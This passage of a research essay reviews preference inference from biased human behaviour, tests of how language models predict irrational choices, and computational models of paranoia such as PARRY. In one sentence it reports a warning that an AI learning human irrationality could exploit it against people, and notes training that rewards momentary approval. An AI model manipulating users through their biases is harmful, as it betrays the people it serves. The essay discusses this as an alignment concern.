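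The AI could ask the man what he wants, but his answer would also be part of his behaviour. A planner that ignores his wants could produce that answer as easily as it produces his choice of lunch. To learn anything from the answer, the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wants, which is a reasonable assumption but still a normative one.

Knowing how a person makes decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She holds a strong hand and calls, which would make sense if she wants money and is going by the cards. It would also make sense if she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that his hand is better. We could tell which if we saw her reasoning, but only if we knew what each step meant. For a human Alice, that would mean interpreting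 what goes on in her brain.

### How far the theorem reaches

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but relying on a contrived one would be odd, because its designer would already have to know the right answer.

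A "reasonable" explanation of a person's behaviour is one that fits human judgements about rationality, but this has no formal definition. If it had one, an AI could search for explanations that satisfied it, which might already solve the problem. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones is therefore presented as a conjecture, not a theorem. The evidence for it is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that thousands of years of study have produced no simple rule for making them. The result about the reversed explanation does not depend on this conjecture.

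The regret bound describes the worst case. It shows that observation can't rule out a disastrous mistake, but not how likely such a mistake is. An AI with even modest assumptions about people might do much better.

So the theorems show that an AI needs some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their wants, but not that it needs a detailed model of their psychology. Even perfect prediction can't replace that assumption, though predictive understanding was often enough in the cooperative games.

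### Supplying the assumptions

Evans and colleagues specified in advance which mistakes their program would consider. The program compares a range of possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future and how randomly they choose. Some foresee how their present bias will affect their later choices, and others don't. The program calculates how likely each of these people would be to act as observed, and gives more weight to those who would be more likely to do so.

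In one example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The program infers that either her choices are very random or she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and goes to the café once. The program still assigns a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, whereas a version that doesn't account for present bias infers that they prefer doughnuts.

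The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and the participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This suggests that the program's normative assumptions match people's, though not that the assumptions are correct. The program avoids the problem of reversed wants because none of the people it can model systematically work against themselves.

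Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to learn what they want. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 one step after that. If the person multiplies rewards *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *t*), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount like this does not generally contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the AI knows how they discount. It isn't clear what "best" means, because the person wants different things before and after buying the membership. Choosing which of those preferences to follow requires another normative assumption.

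Shah and colleagues tried to have the AI learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to represent the planner of simulated people moving around a grid, and assumed that each person plans the same way in similar situations. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this wasn't enough, so in one version they also gave the network some tasks where the reward was known, and in another they started it off as a nearly rational planner.

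When the network started off nearly rational, the rewards it inferred earned about 86% of the maximum on average. Without that start, they earned under 3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from assuming that people are roughly rational, and learning their biases added less. The network also planned imperfectly. For simulated people who made no mistakes, it earned about 87% of the maximum, while an exact model of their planning earned 98%.

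### What mistakes can reveal

In these experiments, mistakes are an obstacle. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that mistakes can also be useful evidence, as long as the AI models them correctly.

If the man in the canteen had no present bias and never slipped, he would skip the cake every day, and the AI would learn only that health is worth more than 6 to him. Suppose instead that he is biased and the AI knows the formula for his bias. On the day, he eats the cake, so half the value of health must be less than 6, and health is worth less than 12. The day before, he prefers to skip it, so a third of the value of health must be more than 3, and health is worth more than 9. Because he is inconsistent, the AI can narrow the value of health to between 9 and 12.

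Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small decision problems. With enough data, all except a form of loss aversion could make behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect rationality would. They found the same in a driving simulation. A driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the AI learned almost nothing about their preferences. Among drivers who planned only a short way ahead, one who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake while the others merged normally, which made their preferences easier to infer.

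The benefit depends on having the right model of the mistakes. When the AI treated systematic mistakes as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias and was wrong only about its strength.

All of these people were simulated, because the researchers could check an AI's conclusions only if they knew what the people really wanted. The theorem implies that finding this out for real people requires assumptions about their mistakes.

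### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. It therefore matters a great deal whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors about what people want.

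In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, an AI can have a model extremely close to a person's real behaviour and still make a very large error in the reward it infers. But their proof relies on an unlikely case, a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the points the AI happens to observe.

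They also proved a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their wants. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

average reward error ≤ (2/*c*) × model error

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model error is the average gap between the AI's predictions and the person's actual choices. Halving the model error then halves the limit on the reward error. Experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people agreed with this.

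This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data has only one correct explanation. Once normative assumptions rule out the degenerate and reversed explanations, a better model of human psychology can steadily improve the AI's estimate of what people want.

The condition may not hold for some people who are severely unwell. The man who reads messages in his neighbours' curtains might want their company. But the more he wants it, the more their imagined warnings might frighten him, and the more he might avoid his neighbours. An AI that expected people to seek out what they want would then mistake his wish for company for a wish to avoid it.

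People's choices also change as they learn what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that recommends films to someone who is still discovering their taste. If the AI assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which film is their favourite, but it isn't guaranteed to learn how much they like the others. It can learn that too if it makes the stronger assumption that the person is noisily rational and that their own estimates of what they like become accurate. But some people don't learn in this way, and the man in the canteen could go on eating cake for years.

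### Mistakes as a way of saving effort

Listing biases one by one is slow, and the list will probably never be complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from a more general idea, resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible ways of using limited time, attention and memory. For example, people follow habits partly because working out a new plan every time would take too much time and effort.

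This gives the AI a reason to prefer some planners to others. People may take shortcuts and overlook things, but it would be strange for them to spend effort on getting the opposite of what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI that started from this idea might avoid the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It would also give more weight to decisions that people thought about longer, so it might take the resolution the man made the day before more seriously than his choice at the counter.

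Economists and engineers have worked out in detail one version of the idea, in which attention takes effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that a person's choices must satisfy if the person is making the best use of limited attention. Some patterns of choice would violate these inequalities, so the assumption can be tested. A 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describes the approach as a way to test for limited rationality. When choices do satisfy the inequalities, many combinations of wants and effort could explain them.

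Resource rationality is promising, but it is still a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered similar ideas. They thought many biases might turn out to be efficient in the conditions in which humans evolved, but that working this out in practice would be extremely difficult. It would also mean assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann reject.

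The idea also fits madness less well than it fits ordinary bias. Jumping to a conclusion after seeing a few beads saves effort, so it might count as a shortcut, but it is harder to see what someone saves by spending months looking for coded messages in curtains.

### Do language models already have the assumptions?

The theorem concerns an AI that starts with only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Language models, by contrast, are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they want, regret what they did and argue about whether someone else was being foolish. This text probably includes thousands of accounts of smokers who want to quit. Developers can also give the models written principles, such as respecting what users would want on reflection. These systems may therefore seem to have already absorbed the normative assumptions they need.

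Much of this is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may learn roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean by imitating how people use them. Asked about the man in the canteen, a current model would almost certainly say that he wants to eat less cake, and it would not seriously suggest that he wants nothing at all. The theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise, because the model has learned human judgements about wants and mistakes.

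Even if this objection is right, an AI still needs normative assumptions and only gets them from a different place, text. Text is a mixed source because people disagree about what is rational and write down their mistakes along with their insights. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports a direct attempt to use a language model's judgement of what counts as a mistake. The researchers had a model estimate how likely each human comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, then lowered *β* for those likely to be biased so that they counted for less in training. In the main tests, three-quarters of the comparisons favoured the biased answer, but the trained system still chose unbiased answers more often than one trained in the standard way.

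For some types of bias, though, the judging model's judgements systematically pointed in the wrong direction. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse the judgements. They could do this because the test questions had correct answers. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A question such as whether someone should leave a secure job to paint has no such answer key.

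Knowing what people want is also different from acting on it. A language model may be able to explain that the smoker wants to quit, while its training rewards whatever users approve of in the moment. If developers treat that approval as a noisy sign of what users want, they repeat the mistake of the AI in the canteen, even though the model could have explained present bias to them. Gorman and Armstrong have also warned that an AI that learns how people are irrational could use that knowledge against them.

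Shared judgement is least helpful where people disagree about whether something is a want or a symptom. The man with the curtains says he wants his neighbours to answer his signals. His sister might say he wants to feel safe, a doctor might say the wish for an answer is part of his illness, and someone who has been through psychosis might object to both speaking for him. All these views appear in the text that language models learn from, so a model trained on it still has to choose which to act on.

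## How well do AI systems predict irrational human choices?

A language model learns from more accounts of human error than anyone could read in a lifetime, which might help it predict irrational choices. Gambles are a convenient test because researchers can calculate which option pays best on average and compare it with what people chose.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A participant chooses between 3 points for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing. The participant takes the certain 3 points, even though the gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many repetitions, is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. Someone who wanted the most points in the long run would take the gamble.

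One possible reason is that people treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are. If an 80% chance felt to this participant like less than 75%, the gamble would seem worth less than 4 × 0.75 = 3 points. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people distort probabilities in this way and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

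### Predicting a choice and making one

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on 9,831 gambling problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. In some runs they asked the model to predict what a participant would choose, and in others to simulate a participant by making the choice itself. These are different abilities, since a gambler who always takes the risk may know that most people wouldn't.

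Both the models' predictions of people's choices and the models' own choices favored the option with the higher expected value more than people did. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher-value option, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for its own choices and only 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions still tracked people's choices to some extent, with a correlation of about 0.61.

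Models that reasoned step by step also gave the same answer each time the researchers repeated a question, whereas different people give different answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would take the guaranteed 3 points rather than gamble. A model that relies on expected value predicts that all 100 will gamble, so it gets the majority wrong and fails to predict any disagreement.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

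Liu and colleagues suspect that models overestimate how rational people are because authors and editors remove mistakes from the books and articles used in training. This is a guess, and the web also contains many forums and memoirs in which people describe their bad decisions. But people tend to write about the decisions they regret, and few would record a small choice such as taking 3 points over a chance at 4.

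### Sharing people's view of one another

The study also tested the reverse task, inferring what people like from what they choose, which is closer to what an assistant has to do. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ranking.

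A model can be poor at predicting people's choices and still interpret them much as people do, because people also tend to interpret each other's choices as if they were rational. GPT-4o's conclusions about the chooser were similar to people's, though both could have been wrong. The similarity held even where people departed from the rational pattern. When the choices were between electric shocks, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with those of rational models.

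People don't always make this assumption. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain routes past a doughnut shop, explanations that mentioned temptation got the highest ratings. The sweets task contains no hint of temptation or regret, so participants had little reason to suspect a mistake. Still, if a model interprets a stranger's behaviour as we would, it will seem to understand people, and we may not notice an error we share with it.

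### Newer models and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested models from spring 2024, now several generations old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, studied models of a similar age, but compared older, smaller and larger versions from the same companies.

Some questions test preferences. In one, from Kahneman and Tversky, you are given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In another version, you are given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble. Yet both versions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

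Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so for three, and the older Claude 2 for one. On questions about beliefs, which test whether someone draws the right conclusion from evidence, the larger and newer models answered less like humans. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

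Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power make models better at statistics. Models may also have memorized some answers, since the $1,000 question is decades old and appears in many textbooks alongside the answer people tend to give.

Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles, which were similar to the classic ones but not copied from them. Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, chose almost exactly as a calculator of expected payoffs would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models matched the calculator less closely, with correlations below 0.5, but they didn't match people well either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku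 4.5 came closest to human choices, with a correlation of 0.42. Comparisons between versions of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups.

Being less rational doesn't by itself make a model human-like. Swapping the order of the two options changed the conversational models' choices much more than people's. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, the leading models chose the option with the highest expected payoff less often, while people chose it more often.

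*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found a similar mix in a small reasoning model from the Qwen3 family. The model barely distorted probabilities and showed little loss aversion, yet it strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds. When the researchers tried to make it afraid through the prompt, it almost stopped gambling, even where the gamble paid better on average. Psychologists expect frightened people to become more cautious but still respond to a better offer. The model came closer to this pattern when the researchers altered its internal activity directly, though the effect was smaller and less reliable.

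Ge and colleagues found that larger models tend to be closer both to people and to the payoff calculator, whereas reasoning training mainly brings models closer to the calculator. The models Bini and colleagues tested came before this kind of training, so the trend towards human-like preferences may not continue.

These newer studies examined the models' own choices. A model that chooses by expected value might still correctly predict that people won't. In 2024, models failed both to choose as people do and to predict people's choices, but that doesn't show that newer models still fail at both.

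### The same choice by a different route

A model and a person may make the same choice in different ways. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. Each possible toss adds $1 to the game's expected value (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8 and so on), so the total has no limit. Yet people will pay only a modest sum to play.

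A language model that also bids a modest sum is answering as people do, but it might be either weighing the risk or repeating what its training text says about the game. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) therefore examines whether models' bids remain coherent when the structure of the game changes.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) looked for such differences in 140,000 shopping decisions by 12 models. They started from a theory of how context affects people. A shopper choosing between a standard and a fancy jar of jam weighs quality against price. In an organic farm shop, jam seems like a luxury, so the shopper pays more attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience shop, it seems like a staple, so price matters more and quality less.

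A model could make the same choices without changing its weights, for example if it added a fixed bonus to anything fancy in the farm shop. The invented numbers below show how to tell a fixed bonus from a change in weights. The score is the value of the extra quality, minus the cost of the extra dollars, plus any bonus. The shopper buys the fancy jar if the score is positive.

| Shopper | Value of extra quality | Cost per extra dollar | Bonus | Score at $2 more | Score at $3 more |
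|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience shop | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Farm shop, new weights | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Farm shop, fixed bonus | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | +1 | −0.5 |

Both farm-shop shoppers buy the fancy jar when it costs $2 more, but only the shopper with new weights buys it when it costs $3 more. Sun and colleagues used the same principle, varying price and quality in small steps to see how sensitive each model was to them.

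Every model chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase, on average more than twice as often. The theory predicts that people buying a treat give less weight to price and more to quality, but the models' weights mostly didn't shift this way. Among the ten models for which the researchers could estimate the weights, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. Just one occurred in 62%, and both weights moved in the opposite direction in 12%.

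The models did fit the theory in one respect, since context mattered most when it was unclear whether a product was a treat or a necessity. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusion about different mechanisms depends on the theory being right about people. Even so, the experiment shows why matching choices are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. This matters for prediction too, because mechanisms that produce the same choices in familiar cases can produce different ones in new cases, as with the two shoppers at $3.

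### A model trained on ten million choices

None of these models had special training in predicting people. Binz and colleagues created a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 records more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants as a test. On (geometric) average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its advantage over Llama when the story of an experiment changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on logic problems, which the researchers had excluded from its extra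 training. So training on real choices can correct much of a language model's tendency to treat people as more rational than they are.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successfully predicting behavior does not imply explaining it, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

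*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised a further suspicion, which Liu and Ding (2025) tested in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* using four experiments on which Centaur did especially well. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four when they deleted the instructions and left only the record of what participants saw and did, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order always to press the J key. In two of the four, it won even when they removed everything except the participants' key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice or to alternate.

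The J test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. The record showed participants pressing other keys as well, so a sensible predictor would ignore the instruction to press J. Centaur also predicted better with the real instructions than without them. The result with only key presses is a more serious problem. If Centaur can beat a psychological theory without any description of the task, its success is little evidence of how people do the task.

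Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked at choices between two products that experts of varying reliability had rated. Another language model suggested that people count the favourable ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule did. The researchers examined the cases that only Centaur got right and saw that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. The researchers then revised the rule to combine both considerations. The new rule predicted about as well as Centaur, and people could understand it.

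### A rational core with something missing?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general account of how language models differ from people in strategic games:

human decision = rational decision + *δ*

model decision = rational decision

Here *δ* is a correction that comes from the limits of human thinking. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, say $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely rational responder would accept a single cent, but people often reject offers below about $3, so *δ* for the smallest acceptable offer is roughly $3.

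Teo argues that people can't fully work out most games, so they rely on shortcuts. Language models learn from text that already contains the worked solutions, so they can reproduce the rational answer without doing the work that people find hard. A model prompted to be loss-averse draws on examples of loss-averse people but still doesn't have their limits. Models that reason at length do work out the answer, but they are limited by computing power and the amount of text they can handle at once. People are limited by working memory, attention and emotion, so models and people should make different errors.

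The equation for people is true by definition, because *δ* is whatever separates their answers from the rational one. The substantive claim is that models have almost no *δ* in well-known games. Teo cites research in which better reasoning brought models closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game, and the reasoning models' behaviour with gambles fits the same pattern.

Other evidence that Teo lists doesn't fit. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so rational players never cooperate. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated 65% of the time, which is further from the rational answer than the 37% for people.

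The studies of gambling and shopping concern individual choices, so they test the idea only indirectly, and they give it mixed support at best. Claude 3 Opus gave irrational, human answers to famous questions whose rational solutions were almost certainly in its training text. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the current option. They had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then face one of three decisions, such as whether to stay in a teaching job or move to another college. Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, given the participants' demographic details and conversation transcripts, reproduced the bias in the group as a whole.

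Teo could reply that these models are only copying text about people. Copying makes no difference for prediction, but it matters for whether a model shares the human mechanism. Teo proposes four tests of whether a model does, but reports no new data. One is to describe the same game in different words. The human correction should stay about the same, while a copied one should change with the wording. The other tests check whether *δ* varies with features such as the stakes, whether its direction matches what loss aversion would predict, and whether earlier rounds affect later ones.

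The evidence supports a narrower version of the proposal. Training models to reason makes their answers more rational, but they still make some irrational choices, which only partly overlap with those humans make.

### From groups to individuals

Language models are best at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Such an experiment might show different messages to different groups and compare their average answers. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results across 476 effects, matching or beating human forecasters, but they systematically overstated the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, discusses the version later published in *Nature* and cautions that predicting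 responses is not the same as understanding people.

A model can also predict how a group will respond without being able to predict any particular person's response. If a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, a model could forecast this exactly without any idea who changed their mind.

Researchers have tried to improve predictions with digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Twins given only demographic information were not significantly less accurate. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was about 0.2, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

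*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires. Most models gave close to typical answers, which keeps the average error low because most people are fairly typical. The errors matter most for people at the extremes. Someone in psychosis may be further from the average than any of these participants, so language models may be poor stand-ins for psychiatric patients.

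A person's past choices may be more informative than a description of them. Psych-101 couldn't show this because it doesn't link the same person's behaviour across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each do several different tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. They also tested the model using a different person's record. In tasks involving risk or delay, the typical probability it gave to the person's actual choice was about 45% with their own record and 42% with someone else's. In tasks such as sorting and estimating, using the person's own record made almost no difference.

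This suggests that the model learned a little about individuals. Its advantage shrank on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on, and in one learning task its predictions varied less from person to person than real behaviour did. The results so far support real predictive understanding of groups and slight predictive understanding of individuals, at least in controlled tasks with a few options.

The safety claim requires an AI to understand why people choose as they do, and better prediction alone would not provide that. The participant who took 3 certain points might dislike uncertainty and have got what they wanted, or they might have misjudged an 80% chance and would gamble if they saw the odds more clearly. Centaur could predict the choice correctly in either case. An AI managing this person's savings would need to distinguish between the two explanations, and none of these experiments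 shows that a model can.

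## Can a machine serve as a model of psychological breakdown?

The people in the gambling and shopping experiments were mostly healthy. Breakdown is harder to study, because researchers can rarely cause it deliberately and watch it develop. They have long used animals as stand-ins, and some now propose using AI systems. A machine might talk so much like a patient that experts can't tell them apart, or it might have the same underlying fault as a patient. Talking like a patient is much easier, and a program did this, within limits, in the early 1970s.

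### A paranoid program

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that plays a paranoid patient in a first psychiatric interview. The interviewer types a sentence and the program types a reply. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes the invented patient as a 28-year-old man who works in a post office, lives alone and bets on horses. A few months earlier, he accused a bookmaker of refusing to pay out and attacked him. It then occurred to him that bookmakers pay the underworld for protection, and he came to believe that the Mafia was out to get him. He is eager to tell this story, but only to someone who seems safe, so he drops hints to see how the interviewer reacts.

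PARRY is based on the theory that a paranoid person searches whatever others say for malice, which people don't normally do. It therefore checks each sentence for a suggestion that the man is mentally ill, then for any mention of the Mafia or killing, and then for subjects he is touchy about, such as his looks, family or religion. It then looks for eight linked topics that lead towards the Mafia. In one sample interview, a question about the police led to a complaint about Italian crooks, then a remark about the underworld, and finally the Mafia.

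The replies also depend on three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, each between 0 and 20. A threat raises fear and an insult raises anger by the rule

new level = old level + *r*(20 − old level)

where *r* is a fraction that depends on the provocation. With *r* = 0.3, for instance, an insult takes anger from 0 to 6, but from 10 only to 13. Anger then drops by 1 after each exchange, and fear by 0.3. Mistrust drops by only 0.05, and every fright or insult raises the minimum it can drop to, so an interviewer can never fully make up for an offence. At high fear, the program asks why the interviewer wants to know, or breaks off the interview. At high anger, it attacks. A compliment lowers anger if mistrust is low but raises it if mistrust is high, as though the man suspected flattery.

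PARRY could interpret little English and mostly looked for key words. When it recognised nothing, it often went back to its story, which looked like the single-mindedness of a paranoid patient. But Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) mention in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage because the replies were beside the point.

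### What the psychiatrists' verdicts show

In their main experiment, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, and another 33 read transcripts. The researchers told none of them that one of the patients might be a program. The psychiatrists generally rated a strongly paranoid version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patients, and a milder version as less paranoid. They nearly always gave a rating of zero to transcripts from patients who weren't paranoid, so talking by teletype didn't by itself make someone seem paranoid.

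In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) told psychiatrists about the program PARRY, sent them one transcript from it and one from a patient, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right and 35 wrong.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The judges could only read the interviews, and the psychiatrists who had asked the questions didn't know there was a program to detect. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves. Paranoia is also unusually easy to imitate, since evasive and irrelevant answers make the imitation more convincing.

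In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) answered the objections he took most seriously, including that PARRY sounded paranoid only because it chose from replies written to sound paranoid. He compared PARRY with a version that picked replies at random, and asked psychiatrists to rate how disordered each one's thinking seemed, from 0 to 9. Real patients averaged 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and the random version 5.94, so the rules for choosing replies did make PARRY seem more like a real patient.

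Colby also conceded the objection that a program can behave like a patient without working like one. In 1971 he and his colleagues had already proposed a harder test, which was to find a treatment that improved the program and see whether it also helped patients. His theory suggested a treatment to try. If paranoid thinking is a defence against humiliation, making people less sensitive to humiliation should reduce the paranoia. He reported no trial of this, but the idea of trying treatments on a machine first has returned with language models.

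### How ordinary learning could produce a delusion

PARRY also leaves out how a person becomes paranoid, since the program starts every interview with the same beliefs. Computational psychiatry tries to fill such gaps by describing disorders as faults in how the brain calculates. For example, Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, describe depression as a pessimistic starting assumption about how much one can control, and paranoia as too strong an expectation that others mean harm.

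The aberrant salience account of psychosis, in which neutral events come to feel important, also has a mathematical version. It builds on a rule of ordinary learning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In its simplest form,

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*m* − *V*)

For the man who finds messages in his neighbours' curtains, *V* is how important he expects a moving curtain to be, from 0 to 1, and *m* is how important it feels when one moves. The prediction error, *m* − *V*, is how surprised he is, and the weight *α* sets how much he learns from the surprise. The rule has the same form as PARRY's rule for fear and anger, but it describes how an expectation builds up over days.

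Suppose *V* starts at 0. On the first morning, a curtain twitches just as the man looks up, which would give anyone a small shock, so *m* = 1. On the next four mornings, the curtains move at ordinary moments, and *m* should be 0. The table shows *V* after each morning, using invented numbers.

| | *α* | Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Morning 3 | Morning 4 | Morning 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
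| Errors weighted too heavily | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Misplaced salience | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Both faults | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With ordinary learning, the coincidence leaves a faint suspicion that fades. If the man gives errors too much weight, a single coincidence nearly convinces him, but he also learns quickly from the uneventful mornings, so the suspicion disappears even faster. With misplaced salience, a disturbance in his brain makes every twitch feel as significant as the first, so *m* stays at 1. He learns at a normal rate, but from a false signal, so *V* keeps rising.

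Researchers have connected this false signal with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain whose release often tracks prediction errors. Amphetamine increases dopamine and can cause psychosis. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recount that in 1958 Connell described 42 patients whose amphetamine psychosis was indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later produced the psychosis in volunteers, and it went away within days after they stopped taking the drug. Drugs that relieved schizophrenia also relieved amphetamine psychosis. This evidence fits the account but doesn't prove it, because amphetamine has many more effects than one number in an equation can represent.

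A high *V* makes moving curtains feel important to the man, but that is also not yet a delusion, because he still has to explain why they feel important. "My neighbours are signalling to me" would explain it, but the rule doesn't determine whether he suspects his neighbours or the Mafia.

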